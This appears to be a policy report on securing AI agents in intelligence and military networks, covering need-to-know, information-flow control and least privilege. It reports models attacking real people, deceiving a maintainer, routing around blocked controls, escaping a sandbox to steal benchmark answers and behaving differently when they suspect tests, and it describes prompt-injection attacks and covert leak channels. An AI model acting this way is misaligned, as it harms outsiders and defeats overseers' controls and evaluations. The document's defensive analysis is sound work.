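Anthropic analysed the July incident itself and said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. That may be true, but Anthropic had a similar incident of its own. Järviniemi and colleagues, drawing on the company's analysis, write that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed that one because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Anthropic found biased reasoning and recklessness across several incidents. In the most serious, Mythos 5 went to great lengths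 to upload a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers install most Python software.

In AISI's simulated challenges, Anthropic's newer models attempted attacks much less often than Mythos 5. But at Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3%, an agency running ten thousand agents would still see about 30 attempted attacks if its own tasks led to attacks as often as these challenges did.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case. The models could not reliably tell the test scenarios apart from real use. Hacking challenges, which reward a model for breaking into things, may bring out more misconduct than ordinary office work does.

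### Models that recognize tests

The fall in misconduct is hard to interpret because newer models are also better at recognizing tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested in only 2% of AISI's simulated hacking challenges. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked much less, raised it far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from models behaving well because they suspected a test.

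Models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. In one AISI test before the release of Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic has tried to measure whether models also act on this suspicion. It used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a second model scored how far awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the scoring threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three recent predecessors. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company had not estimated whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

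A model's suspicion that it is being tested can skew the results in either direction. A model that suspects it is being graded may behave better than it would in actual use, so the test makes it look safer than it is. A model may also behave worse if it thinks its surroundings are fake, because it treats the victims as imaginary. In 89% of its runs in the simulated challenges, GPT-6 Astra stated that the responses from its software tools were fabricated. This was correct, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on a real network.

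A model's belief that nothing is real is a poor safeguard because it can be wrong. In July, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" while it was on the real internet. The bomber crew at Minot thought their missiles were inert, but the missiles carried real warheads. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has correctly identified the test. That seems right for a military network, where exercises and real operations can look much the same on a screen.

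Artificial tests can show that a model is capable of a harmful act, and comparing similar scenarios can show what makes the act more likely, but neither can show how often it would happen in a different workplace. AISI's figures come from hacking challenges, and its researchers say they have no evidence about how well the results carry over to other tasks. A test that finds no harmful act is especially hard to interpret, because the model may have been well behaved, may have recognized the test, or may not have faced a situation that would prompt it to act harmfully. In their memo on AI insiders, Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the circumstances of their intended use. For an intelligence agency, that would mean using realistic files and tasks on a copy of its own network.

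### An insider, a counterintelligence problem or software?

People who take these risks seriously disagree about what kind of problem an embedded AI is, and this disagreement affects which office would be responsible for it.

Pistillo and colleagues treat the risk from an AI model with classified access as an insider problem, "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by staff. They argue that the programmes meant to catch insiders may not naturally cover it. They point out that most of the relevant frameworks, though not all, are worded to apply to people. For example, Section 951 of the 2017 defence authorization act and the Pentagon's main instruction on insider threats both refer to "a person", and the security rules for contractors define an insider as "personnel".

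An insider-threat office can review an employee's computer activity and recommend suspending their clearance, but if its mandate covers only persons, it may have no authority to do the same for a model. The memo proposes a programme for AI insiders that would define which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, monitor models continuously and set out how to contain one that misbehaves.

The memo is more convincing about the harm than about the remedy. A leaked file does the same damage whoever leaks it, but a model has no finances to disclose, and an agency can tempt a thousand copies of it as a test, which it can't do with an employee. Two of the memo's main recommendations, adversarial testing and technical controls, come more from software engineering than from personnel security. Other rules already address some of the risk. For example, the agents on GenAI.mil run under a formal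 authorization to operate. It is insider programmes specifically that don't cover AI, and their record with people suggests that extending them to AI would not be enough.

Graves prefers to treat embedded AI as a counterintelligence problem, because a model can do harm without stealing anything. She quotes Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, who said in April 2026 that within a couple of years AI co-workers would "help draft key judgments" on the agency's analytic platforms. A model in that position determines which reports an analyst sees first and which are left out. She compares such a model to Kim Philby, the Soviet spy who rose to head the anti-Soviet section of Britain's MI6. Philby stole secrets and also helped shape what British and American intelligence believed about Moscow.

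She proposes giving the job to a cleared counterintelligence officer with technical training, who would work for the agency rather than the developer. The officer would track which data each model had used and which reports it had influenced, and would recheck models periodically, as agencies do with staff. If a model turned out to be unreliable, the officer would work out which past judgements to reopen, since correcting the model would not withdraw an intelligence estimate that a president had already read.

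Counterintelligence looks for betrayal, but a model's slanted summary may be an ordinary mistake. Graves distinguishes the two in principle and leaves wrong answers to people who test for accuracy. In a single report, though, an omission caused by a bad goal looks the same as one caused by a misreading. An office that expects deception could spend years on the wrong explanation, as the FBI did when it pursued an innocent CIA officer for Hanssen's crimes. Her proposal to record which reports a model influenced avoids this problem because the record is useful whatever the cause.

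The third view is that a model is software and an agency should secure it that way. AISI comes close to this in the lessons it drew from July, although it also studies alignment. AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models in them behave as expected. It is tightening its controls on internet access and building monitors that can block an action as it happens. Neither measure depends on knowing what a model is trying to do, so both can work against a clumsy or hijacked agent as well as a misaligned one.

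Martin and Mercer argue that cyber security is necessary but can't solve the problem alone, and the July case supports them. Conventional controls check whether a user has permission to open a connection or a file. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the harm came from what Mythos 5 did with it, including its attempts to deceive a person. A network filter can block a website, but it can't easily distinguish an honest message to a colleague from a manipulative one. The maintainer's suspicion stopped the malicious code. Unlike ordinary software, the July agents also kept looking for another route when a control blocked the first one.

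Treating the model as software is still the best place for an agency to start, because the controls don't depend on diagnosing the model correctly. But this approach doesn't settle who acts after a control fails. If an agent on a classified network sent a passage to the wrong compartment, the network's engineers could block the route, an insider-threat office could suspend the model, and a counterintelligence officer could check which reports the model had handled. Unless the agency decides in advance who is in charge, each office could reasonably assume that another is responsible.

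## Can need-to-know be enforced on a model that reads across compartments?

Need-to-know was among the first security rules that computer scientists expressed mathematically, and their work is still a good guide to what an agency can require of an AI model. An agency can control fairly reliably which files a model reads. It has less control over what the model reveals after reading them, and the least control over what the model learned in training.

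### No reading up, no writing down

In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation devised rules for Air Force computers whose users had different clearances. Under these rules, every file and every running program has a label with a level, such as secret, and a set of compartments. A program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's and the program's label includes all the file's compartments ("no reading up"). It may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's and the file's label includes all the program's compartments ("no writing down").

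The ban on writing down guards against compromised software. Bell and LaPadula trusted an officer who had read top-secret reports to write unclassified messages, but they did not trust the officer's programs, because an enemy might have hidden an instruction in one to copy top-secret text into a file that anyone could open. Prompt injection creates the same danger for a model, even though its user may be entirely loyal.

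Suppose an agency is tracking a freighter that may be carrying missile parts. It keeps satellite images of the port in one compartment, reports from a clerk in the port office in another, and the navy's plan to board the ship in a third. If an AI assistant reads material from the first two, its answer must be marked with both compartments, even if it seems to draw only on the images, because nobody can tell from the finished text which material shaped it. The output is marked with the highest classification level the assistant has read and every compartment it has read from.

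The same rule works with lists of permitted readers. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give the example of one document that A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read. Only B and C may read anything derived from both, so adding a source can shorten the list but never lengthen it.

*LLM Censorship* (2023) applies the rules to language models by giving each model a single level, which serves as both its clearance and its classification as a tool. The scheme allows a tool's output to have a different level from the tool. But an agency can safely give an answer a lower label only if it knows which sources shaped the answer. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), nobody can yet track labels precisely through a language model, so the only safe assumption is that anything in the model's input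 may appear in its output.

### Fetching only what the user may see

A model can't reveal a secret that was never in its training data or its input. Many agencies therefore keep their files outside the model and fetch a few relevant ones for each question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes the version that several companies sell to the Pentagon. Software searches documents the analyst is allowed to read, then passes what it finds to a commercial model, which writes the answer. Many such systems delete the exchange when the session ends.

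Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs one of these companies, gives the example of an Iraq analyst who asks an AI assistant for the real names of the agency's sources in an Asian country. If the assistant could draw only on a restricted library, it could not reveal those names. Raymond has a product to sell, but his reasoning holds as long as the software checks permissions at the right moment.

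The system should check a user's permissions before it searches. Many systems instead fetch the best-matching passages first and then remove any the user may not see. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems and cites an experiment by Namboothiri in which this fetch-then-filter design exposed unauthorized text in 86% of queries. When Budigi and Sirigiri built the check into the database, leakage between customers fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries.

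These results depend on accurate labels. Some retrieval defences became vulnerable when an experimenter corrupted 5% to 10% of the documents' labels. Using AI to work out who should see what is not an obvious improvement, since one AI filter scored 0.89 on a standard accuracy measure, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94 on the same task.

Permission checks also stop helping once the model has the text. An agency might want to give the shipping analyst a summary of the clerk's reports that conceals the details. Liu and colleagues tested that kind of protection on Wikipedia articles and scientific papers. They blocked any answer text that matched eight consecutive words of a protected source, which eliminated long verbatim copying. An attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the last answer, still recovered 48% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight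 model. Such a filter would stop the assistant from quoting the clerk's reports at length but could still let it reveal the sailing date.

Most published defences have faced easier tests. Of the 118 studies, 108 reported that their method improved protection, but only 11 tested it against an attacker who could ask several questions and learn from the answers, as a curious colleague would.

### Labels that travel with the data

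Retrieval checks suit an assistant that answers one person's questions, but they are not enough for an agent that also sends messages and edits files. The officer planning to board the freighter may read all three compartments, but her agent must not quote the port clerk in an email to the shipping analyst. To prevent this, information-flow control software attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label through every step of the agent's work, and checks it before the agent acts.

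Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues introduced, is the best-known version. Once a basic agent reads a restricted report, everything it does afterwards inherits the report's restriction label. FIDES avoids much of this by storing the text under a variable name, such as "report 3", and showing the agent only the name. The agent can use the mail program to send report 3 to someone, and the software checks whether that person may read it.

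When the agent needs to know what a hidden report contains, FIDES can pass the text to a second, isolated model that has no tools and ask for a limited answer, such as yes or no. Such an answer carries little information, so a policy can allow the agent to use it where it could not use the full text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging. Attackers planted instructions in the material the agents read. They succeeded 152 times against a basic agent with no checks, and never with the checks on. The checks alone cut the basic agent's completion rate on office tasks from 75% to 37%. FIDES, with its hidden variables, completed 59% under the same checks. These figures are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. OpenAI's later o1 used the variables better, raising success on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

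These numbers are weaker evidence about compartments than they appear, because in the tests FIDES hid data that was untrustworthy, not data that was confidential. The experiment therefore provides a lot of evidence about hijacking, but less about how well an agent would work if half of what it read were secret from half of its correspondents.

FIDES also blocks only direct flows of data. If the planner's agent books a helicopter as soon as it reads the clerk's report, anyone who can see the booking system may guess that the ship is about to sail. Costa and colleagues left this gap deliberately, because closing it would essentially bar the agent from using any less restricted tool after reading a secret. Limited answers can also reveal a secret when combined. For example, five yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one day in a month.

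Somebody has to lower the labels on some outputs, or the agency's most useful reports will reach almost no one. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a separate call to a language model, which compares the protected records with the proposed output and approves the output only if the two are unrelated. This is stricter than asking the agent to police itself, but it makes a system valued mainly for its fixed rules depend on a model's judgement again. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that measure how much information an output carries about each source. An agency would still have to decide how much of a clerk's report an output may reveal, and when an informant's life is at stake, it may have to allow none.

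### What the model remembers

Many agents keep notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat themselves. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, warn that such an agent can bring up sensitive material from an earlier session in a later one. The planner's assistant might discuss the boarding plan on Monday, store a summary, and use that summary on Tuesday while drafting a port report for a wider audience.

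The simplest remedy is a separate memory for each compartment. Zhang and colleagues propose a stronger separation, in which a persistent agent holds the long-term record and creates a temporary agent for each task. Software gives the temporary agent only the information its task needs and checks the agent's answer before anything returns to the long-term record. A planted instruction that hijacks the temporary agent should then disappear with it.

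A shared memory can also work if every entry keeps its label. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that writes its whole plan before it opens any file. Software checks the plan against the labels and then carries it out exactly. The planning model sees only descriptions of stored results, and a stored result gets its original label back when a later plan uses it. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on a version of AgentDojo with linked tasks.

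The checks cut task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. Girrens and Wang attribute most of the loss to rules against acting on untrusted data, so rules about secrecy alone might reduce completion less. In intelligence work, unlike in their office tasks, a description can itself be secret. A memory entry titled "plan to board the freighter" reveals the important part before anyone opens it.

Deleting an agent's memories can also leave the information recoverable. Retrieval systems usually index documents as lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and an attacker can sometimes turn those numbers back into text. Liu and colleagues cite work by Chakraborttii and colleagues showing that deleted entries can remain recoverable in an index until someone rebuilds it. An agency that clears an agent's notes after a spill would have to clear the index too.

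### What the model has learned

Need-to-know is hardest to enforce on reports used to train the model. Training adjusts billions of weights a little at a time, and nobody can identify which ones hold a particular report. If the port clerk's cover is in danger, an agency can delete the clerk's reports from a library in minutes, but the only equally dependable way to remove them from a trained model is to train a new one without them. Under the Bell–LaPadula rules, the whole model takes the highest classification level and every compartment in its training data, so almost nobody could use it.

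In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, training would take place in accredited data centres, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials planned to try unclassified material first, such as commercial satellite images.

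Those arrangements protect the data from outsiders during training, but they do less to keep cleared staff who use the finished model from seeing information they have no need to know. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, AI policy researcher Aalok Mehta worried that such a model could reveal classified information to personnel without the right clearance. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, told German it was "kind of a Catch-22," because a model trained on enough information to be useful contains too much.

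The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 makes need-to-know even harder to enforce by ordering exchanges of data and models across enclaves, which are networks that each run under a single security policy. When a trained model moves from one enclave to another, whatever it has learned moves with it.

Researchers have tried to build access control into the model itself. Some train it to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, as *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) explains. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that steers the model's internal activity away from topics the user isn't permitted to discuss. Both methods leave the restricted knowledge in the weights, so the agency can't be sure that an unusual question won't get around the restriction.

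Separate training gives a firmer boundary. An agency can leave the main model free of classified data and train a small add-on, called an adapter, for each compartment. Software then loads only the adapters that match the user's permissions. *SecureLLM* (2024) combines separately trained versions this way, on the reasoning that a component that never runs for a user can't leak to that user. The experiments used database queries and Llama-2-7B, already a weak model in 2024, so they provide little evidence about intelligence analysis. According to *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), *LOCKET*, a 2026 system that ties adapters to secret keys, controls which adapter answers "but not what that adapter has learned". This limit applies to the whole approach, so everyone with access to the port-clerk adapter could potentially extract all of the clerk's reports.

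Separating models by classification level is easier than separating them by compartment. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) starts from NATO's four classification levels, which could need as few as four models. But access to compartments can be granted in any combination. Three compartments allow seven combinations and ten allow 1,023, so an agency can't train a complete model for each one. Adapters reduce how much has to be trained, but only if they still work well when combined.

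The cautious approach is to train on unclassified material and supply classified information through retrieval. The Army's TRACLM model learned military language only from public, unclassified documents, according to *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024). Vincent reported that by September 2026 officials were describing early deployments of military-tuned frontier models, though such tuning does not necessarily involve classified data.

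### One question, six designs

The images show that the freighter should finish loading within about a week. The clerk reports that it will sail on 14 May, and the navy plans to board it on 16 May. The shipping analyst, who is allowed to see only the images, asks when the freighter will leave.

| Design of the assistant | What the shipping analyst learns | What may leak |
|---|---|---|
| One model reads every file and has orders to keep secrets | "14 May", or a refusal | The date, and a hint that the agency has a source in the port |
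| Retrieval checks permissions before searching | "Within about a week" | Any clerk's report that someone filed with the images |
| Each compartment has its own assistant and memory | "Within about a week" | Text that staff paste from one assistant into another |
| One agent tracks labels across all three compartments | "Within about a week", if it has read only the images in this session | Clues from the timing or choice of its actions |
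| One model has trained on all three compartments | Perhaps "14 May", with no record of where it came from | Potentially anything in the three compartments, to any user |
| Each compartment has its own trained adapter | An estimate based on the images | Anything the image adapter has learned, to anyone who may use it |

Selective refusals leak information. If the assistant gives an analyst a date for every ship but one, and answers "I can't discuss that" for the last, the analyst learns that somebody has information about that ship. The retrieval design avoids this because the assistant gets no sign that a report is missing.

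The planner may read everything, so a label-tracking agent can tell her that the ship will sail two days before the boarding. Three separate assistants would each give her a correct answer, but she would have to notice the problem herself, which is one way that dividing data makes insights easier to miss. On balance, retrieval with early checks looks like the best default for people with narrow access. Label tracking is worth its extra failures mainly for the few people whose work crosses compartments.

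### Harmless facts that add up to a secret

All of these designs rely on each secret being in a document with the right label, but some secrets emerge only when documents are combined. A squadron's fuel orders, cancelled leave and hotel bookings may each be unclassified, yet together they may reveal where it is going next month. Officials call this aggregation, or classification by compilation. Executive Order 13526 lets an agency classify a collection of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that needs protection and that no item reveals on its own.

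An answer takes the highest classification among its sources, so one drawn from three unclassified files is labeled unclassified, even if the combined information ought to be secret. An agent could write such an answer while following both Bell–LaPadula rules.

In practice, people's limited time and attention provide some protection. A clerk who handles hotel bookings doesn't usually read fuel orders. Ten thousand documents contain about 50 million possible pairs, and no analyst will check each one for a connection. A strong model can read the whole collection and pick out the connections that matter. The army researchers who built TRACLM called compilation a risk with all language models, even though theirs had never been given a classified document. The risk also applies to GenAI.mil, whose users work with a great deal of material, all of it unclassified.

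An agency can classify a whole database when it knows that the contents together reveal a secret, or limit how many different sources one assistant may combine. It can also check finished answers against a list of secrets that must not be released. But the checker would need access to those secrets, so it would need a higher security label than its users. Its refusals could also hint at what the secrets are. An intelligence agency cannot simply forbid aggregation either, because it employs analysts to put scattered facts together.

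### Copies that know different things but behave alike

Compartments were designed for insiders who become disloyal independently of one another. Suppose an agency has ten compartments with one analyst in each, and every analyst has an independent 1% chance of being disloyal. There is nearly a 10% chance that the agency loses at least one compartment, but practically no chance that it loses all ten. Now suppose it puts a copy of the same model in each compartment, and the model has a 1% chance of having a hidden tendency to betray secrets whenever it can. The average loss is still a tenth of a compartment, but it now comes from a 1% chance of losing all ten at once.

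Separate memories do not change this, because they divide knowledge among the copies without changing their dispositions. Separate adapters may alter behaviour somewhat, but the copies still share the underlying model, where a bad tendency is likely to have originated. Compartments therefore contain leaks much better than they contain misalignment that all the copies share.

The all-or-nothing case is an extreme, because copies in different situations can behave differently. In July 2026, AISI found that Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in some runs but not in others. A hijacked copy is also closer to a disloyal individual, because a malicious email in one compartment reaches only the agent that reads it. A misaligned copy that knows only about satellite images has less information to leak or use in planning than one that has read everything.

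Controls outside the model still help against a disposition shared by every copy, since they apply to all of them. The design in *APPA* (2026) treats the model as untrusted and assumes that it may propose any action. Costa and colleagues count the model among the trusted parts of FIDES and expect the danger to come from outside data. An agency worried about misalignment should prefer *APPA*'s assumption, because a misaligned model could deliberately leak information through the gaps FIDES permits, for example by encoding it in the order of its actions. Some harm involves no forbidden flow of data. For example, every copy could quietly leave bad news out of its summaries while all the data labels remained correct.

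### Who writes the labels?

The Pentagon's October 2026 classification pilot would use AI in the labelling itself, through Air Force tools called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). An original decision is the first judgement that a piece of information needs protection. Other staff then copy the marking into every document that uses the information.

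"Reference" could mean a searchable register of officials' decisions or a system that makes the decisions. DefenseScoop notes that designated human officials have historically made these decisions, and the Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models it would use. In an August notice, the Air Force had asked for a way to manage classified information through its whole life cycle so that forces could share data faster (Intelligence Community News, *Air Force posts ACME RFI*). By 24 November the Pentagon was rolling the system out (Federal News Network, *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026)).

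There is a strong case for automating classification. Hundreds of officials do it with outdated tools, and they often classify too much. Josh Wallin, a defence researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that most of the information probably isn't sensitive enough for a wrong label to matter much. AI is also much better at classification than older software, which mainly matched keywords. In an earlier Pentagon project, researchers trained models to distinguish a kiloton of grain in an agriculture document from a kiloton in a weapons document, according to Federal News Network's *DoD study sees ‘big breakthrough’ with using AI for declassification* (2024).

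Wallin also warned that AI could misclassify information faster, and that an adversary could piece together secrets from a larger supply of declassified documents. If ACME labelled the department's backlog of 140 million pages with 99.9% accuracy, 140,000 pages would have the wrong label. A single system may also repeat the same mistake wherever a certain phrase appears, whereas the mistakes of hundreds of officials are scattered. An adversary who discovered the pattern could use it to find mislabelled pages.

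A wrong label also defeats the other protections without triggering them. In the 1980s the computer scientist John McLean pointed out that a system could obey both Bell–LaPadula rules and still protect nothing, by relabelling every file as unclassified before opening it. An AI that can lower labels could do the same. Once it marks the clerk's report as a routine port notice, retrieval software working as designed will deliver the report to everyone entitled to read port notices.

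*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) works through a smaller case. An AI assistant receives 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing, and only some of the lines have markings. An analyst with only a secret clearance asks for a summary. The assistant might disclose top-secret material if it marks every doubtful line unclassified and includes it, or if it includes those lines without marking them. The paper prefers that the assistant suggest markings for a human to confirm and summarize only the lines already marked secret or below. To enforce this, the paper proposes removing the assistant's permission to edit the notes or to write summaries from unmarked lines.

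That is a sensible division of labour, but it still breaks the rule against writing down, because the assistant reads the top-secret lines before it writes a secret-level summary, and they may influence its wording. Using two copies of the assistant would fix this. One, working at top secret, would propose markings and send them to a human reviewer. The other would receive only the lines the reviewer had confirmed as secret or below, and would write the summary. The reviewer should also mark a random sample of lines before seeing the model's suggestions, because a reviewer who sees the suggestions first may simply agree with them.

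## Does least privilege work for an agent whose task is not known in advance?

Least privilege works only partly for an agent whose task is not known in advance. An agency can list things the agent must never do, and ordinary software can enforce that list reliably. It is much harder to work out the smallest set of permissions a new task needs, because people value agents for choosing their own steps.

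### A request is not a list of steps

Least privilege is easy to apply to a phone app. As *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points out, the developer chooses the app's permissions before anyone installs it, and a reviewer can read the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no fixed program to review, because it receives a request in ordinary language and decides on the steps as it goes.

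Suppose a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website where programmers track faults. The agent needs permission only to open that page and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to comment. Software could wipe the agent's working memory and predict new permissions, which is safe but discards what the agent has learned. If the agent keeps its memory, text that an attacker planted there could influence the new permissions.

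*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines least privilege for agents precisely, using T_q, the smallest set of actions that would fulfil a request q. An agent that takes any action outside T_q has escalated its privileges, even if its account permits the action. An investigator could use this definition to judge an agent afterwards, but it is hard to use as a control in advance because, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, often nobody knows T_q until someone has done the task.

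### One repair, five permissions

Suppose a spare-parts server at a naval base stops accepting orders overnight, and a technician tells an agent to "find and patch the fault on this server". The agency can limit the agent at five points.

The agency can start by limiting which tools the agent sees. This repair needs tools that read logs, install patches and restart software, so the agency can hide the tools for sending email and managing user accounts. Hiding tools is a crude measure on its own. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that chose an agent's tools before the agent started work. It stopped fewer attacks than their own system and blocked more legitimate work, because it had to allow each tool completely or not at all.

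The agency can also decide at each step which tools the agent may use. While the agent is diagnosing the fault, it needs only read access. The installation tool can stay locked until the agent has named a fault and the server has a fresh backup.

The next things to limit are the arguments, the details an agent fills in when it uses a tool. The agent may install software, but only on this server and only from the navy's approved library. Without those limits, the agent could use the same tool to install any program on any machine it can reach.

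The fourth limit applies to the data that comes back. Server logs can contain usernames, addresses of other machines and occasionally a password that someone typed into the wrong field, while the agent probably needs only the past day's error messages. But limits on single requests don't control the total. An agent that may fetch 50 personnel records at a time can collect 50,000 in a thousand requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, identifies limiting such accumulation as one of the two main unsolved problems, along with enforcing permissions while an agent is running.

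Finally, the agent may start a sub-agent, a helper that does part of the job. A helper that searches the manufacturer's manuals needs the text of the error message, but not the technician's login or the right to install anything. Permissions should shrink, or at least never grow, each time one agent hands work to another.

Now suppose the agent finds that the spare-parts server is working, and that orders are failing because a security certificate has expired on a separate login server, which the agent is not allowed to access. A human technician would phone a colleague, but the agent has to ask for more access. A malicious line planted in a log file could make it send the same request.

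### Keeping the decision outside the model

A policy gate is software outside the model that allows or refuses each action the model proposes. An agency could instead tell the model what not to do, but models don't always comply. AISI found that Mythos 5 sometimes attacked an outside software project against its instructions.

*Systems Security Foundations* makes the general case for a gate that checks a model's proposed actions against fixed rules. If a model refuses forbidden actions 99% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The gate produces the same result for the same proposal every time, however persuasive the text that led the model to make it.

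The gate has to check every action. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies in five countries, describes a customer-support agent that checks its permissions only at start-up. When an attacker later takes over one of its components, the agent keeps relying on the old approvals.

It also has to check actions at a level where a rule can tell them apart. Some agents operate a computer by clicking and typing, and a rule about clicks can't distinguish approving a payment from closing a window. One remedy is to check the messages the browser sends to websites, where the two actions look different. Progent's gate can run as a relay between an agent and its tools, so an agency can add it without changing the agent's code. However, the relay can't check calls to tools built into the agent.

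An agent may also find a way around the controls. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI gave several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, a hacking benchmark with the usual safeguards turned off. The models exploited an unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet, then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models, to find the benchmark's answers. A gate should therefore be simple enough to inspect thoroughly and run where the agent cannot alter it.

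### Who writes the policy?

An administrator can write the gate's rules by hand for a nightly backup, but this is impractical for thousands of different requests a day. Hand-written policies also contain mistakes, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes in its critique of Progent.

Progent gives most of this work to a language model. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the model uses the user's request and the list of available tools to write an initial policy, such as "allow the log reader on the spare-parts server". The gate blocks any action that matches no rule. As the agent gathers more information, the model can propose changes to the policy.

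A separate program called a solver then compares the new policy with the old one. If the new policy allows only actions that the old one allowed, Progent applies it automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. In the naval repair, Progent could narrow "any approved patch" to one particular patch by itself, but access to the login server would need approval. A planted instruction might fool the language model, but the solver would still flag the extra permission.

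Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks that Microsoft researchers also used to test FIDES. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it, but other restrictions have reduced task completion much more.

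These tests were deliberately pessimistic, because Progent automatically approved every expansion of the policy, as a careless user might. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Most of the benefit came from the initial policy, which cut the attack success rate to 2.5% without any updates. The agents ran mainly on GPT-4o, an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted most attacks on its own, Progent cut the success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

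The language model, the approver and the user can each cause a policy to be wrong. In most of the ASB failures, the model had allowed a malicious tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have spotted these tools without already knowing which ones to trust. An approver can also accept an expansion of the policy too readily, and a user can make a request so vague that it justifies too much access. "Sort out the server" could justify far more than "find and patch the fault".

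*Extending the Formalism* warns that malicious text in a tool's output could lead Progent to relax its own limits. The warning seems to describe an earlier version, since Progent now treats every expansion of permissions as a separate decision. It still applies to any agency that approves expansions automatically.

Only 6% of policy updates in the AgentDojo tests were expansions, few enough for one user to review easily. But if an agency's agents produced 10,000 updates a day, its staff would have to judge 600 expansions and would probably start approving them without much thought.

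Progent also does not prevent misleading text or harm that an agent can do with the permissions its task requires. Both gaps matter in intelligence work, where an agent allowed to read ten reports and write a summary could leave out the most important one without any extra permission.

### Rules that hold for every task

Ji and colleagues' SEAgent instead uses mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that users and programs cannot override. The Bell–LaPadula rules for classified files are the standard military example.

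SEAgent attaches fixed security labels to every agent, tool and database, then tracks the path by which a request reaches a tool. Depending on the path, it allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a home assistant can read visitors' messages and open the front door. A visitor who is not allowed to open the door leaves a message telling the assistant to open it. A rule could block the assistant from opening the door whenever the request came from a visitor's message.

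Rules like this suit an agent with an unknown task because nobody has to predict its steps. A ban on sending passwords to outside websites makes sense during a repair, a backup or a job nobody has thought of yet. But such rules are too coarse to establish, for example, whether a particular repair requires a restart. Agencies can combine them with task-specific policies, and Progent already lets an administrator set permanent rules that those policies can't override.

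In Ji and colleagues' tests, no attack on SEAgent succeeded, and the agents it protected completed about as many tasks as unprotected ones. However, they assume that agents exceed their privileges only when an outsider prompts them to. That assumption failed in AISI's July tests, where Mythos 5 attacked strangers without any outsider telling it to. SEAgent's rules would apply to a misaligned agent too, but Ji and colleagues' tests don't show whether the rules would stop an agent that searches for gaps on its own.

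### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has valid permissions and uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. The computer scientist Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. In his example, a compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user who lacked that permission told the compiler to save some output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it.

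Language models make this mistake easier to cause because an attacker can just ask. The six agencies' guidance describes an agent with broad permission to install software patches. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and, "while you are at it", clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its account has permission to delete the logs and nothing checks whether the person asking also has that permission.

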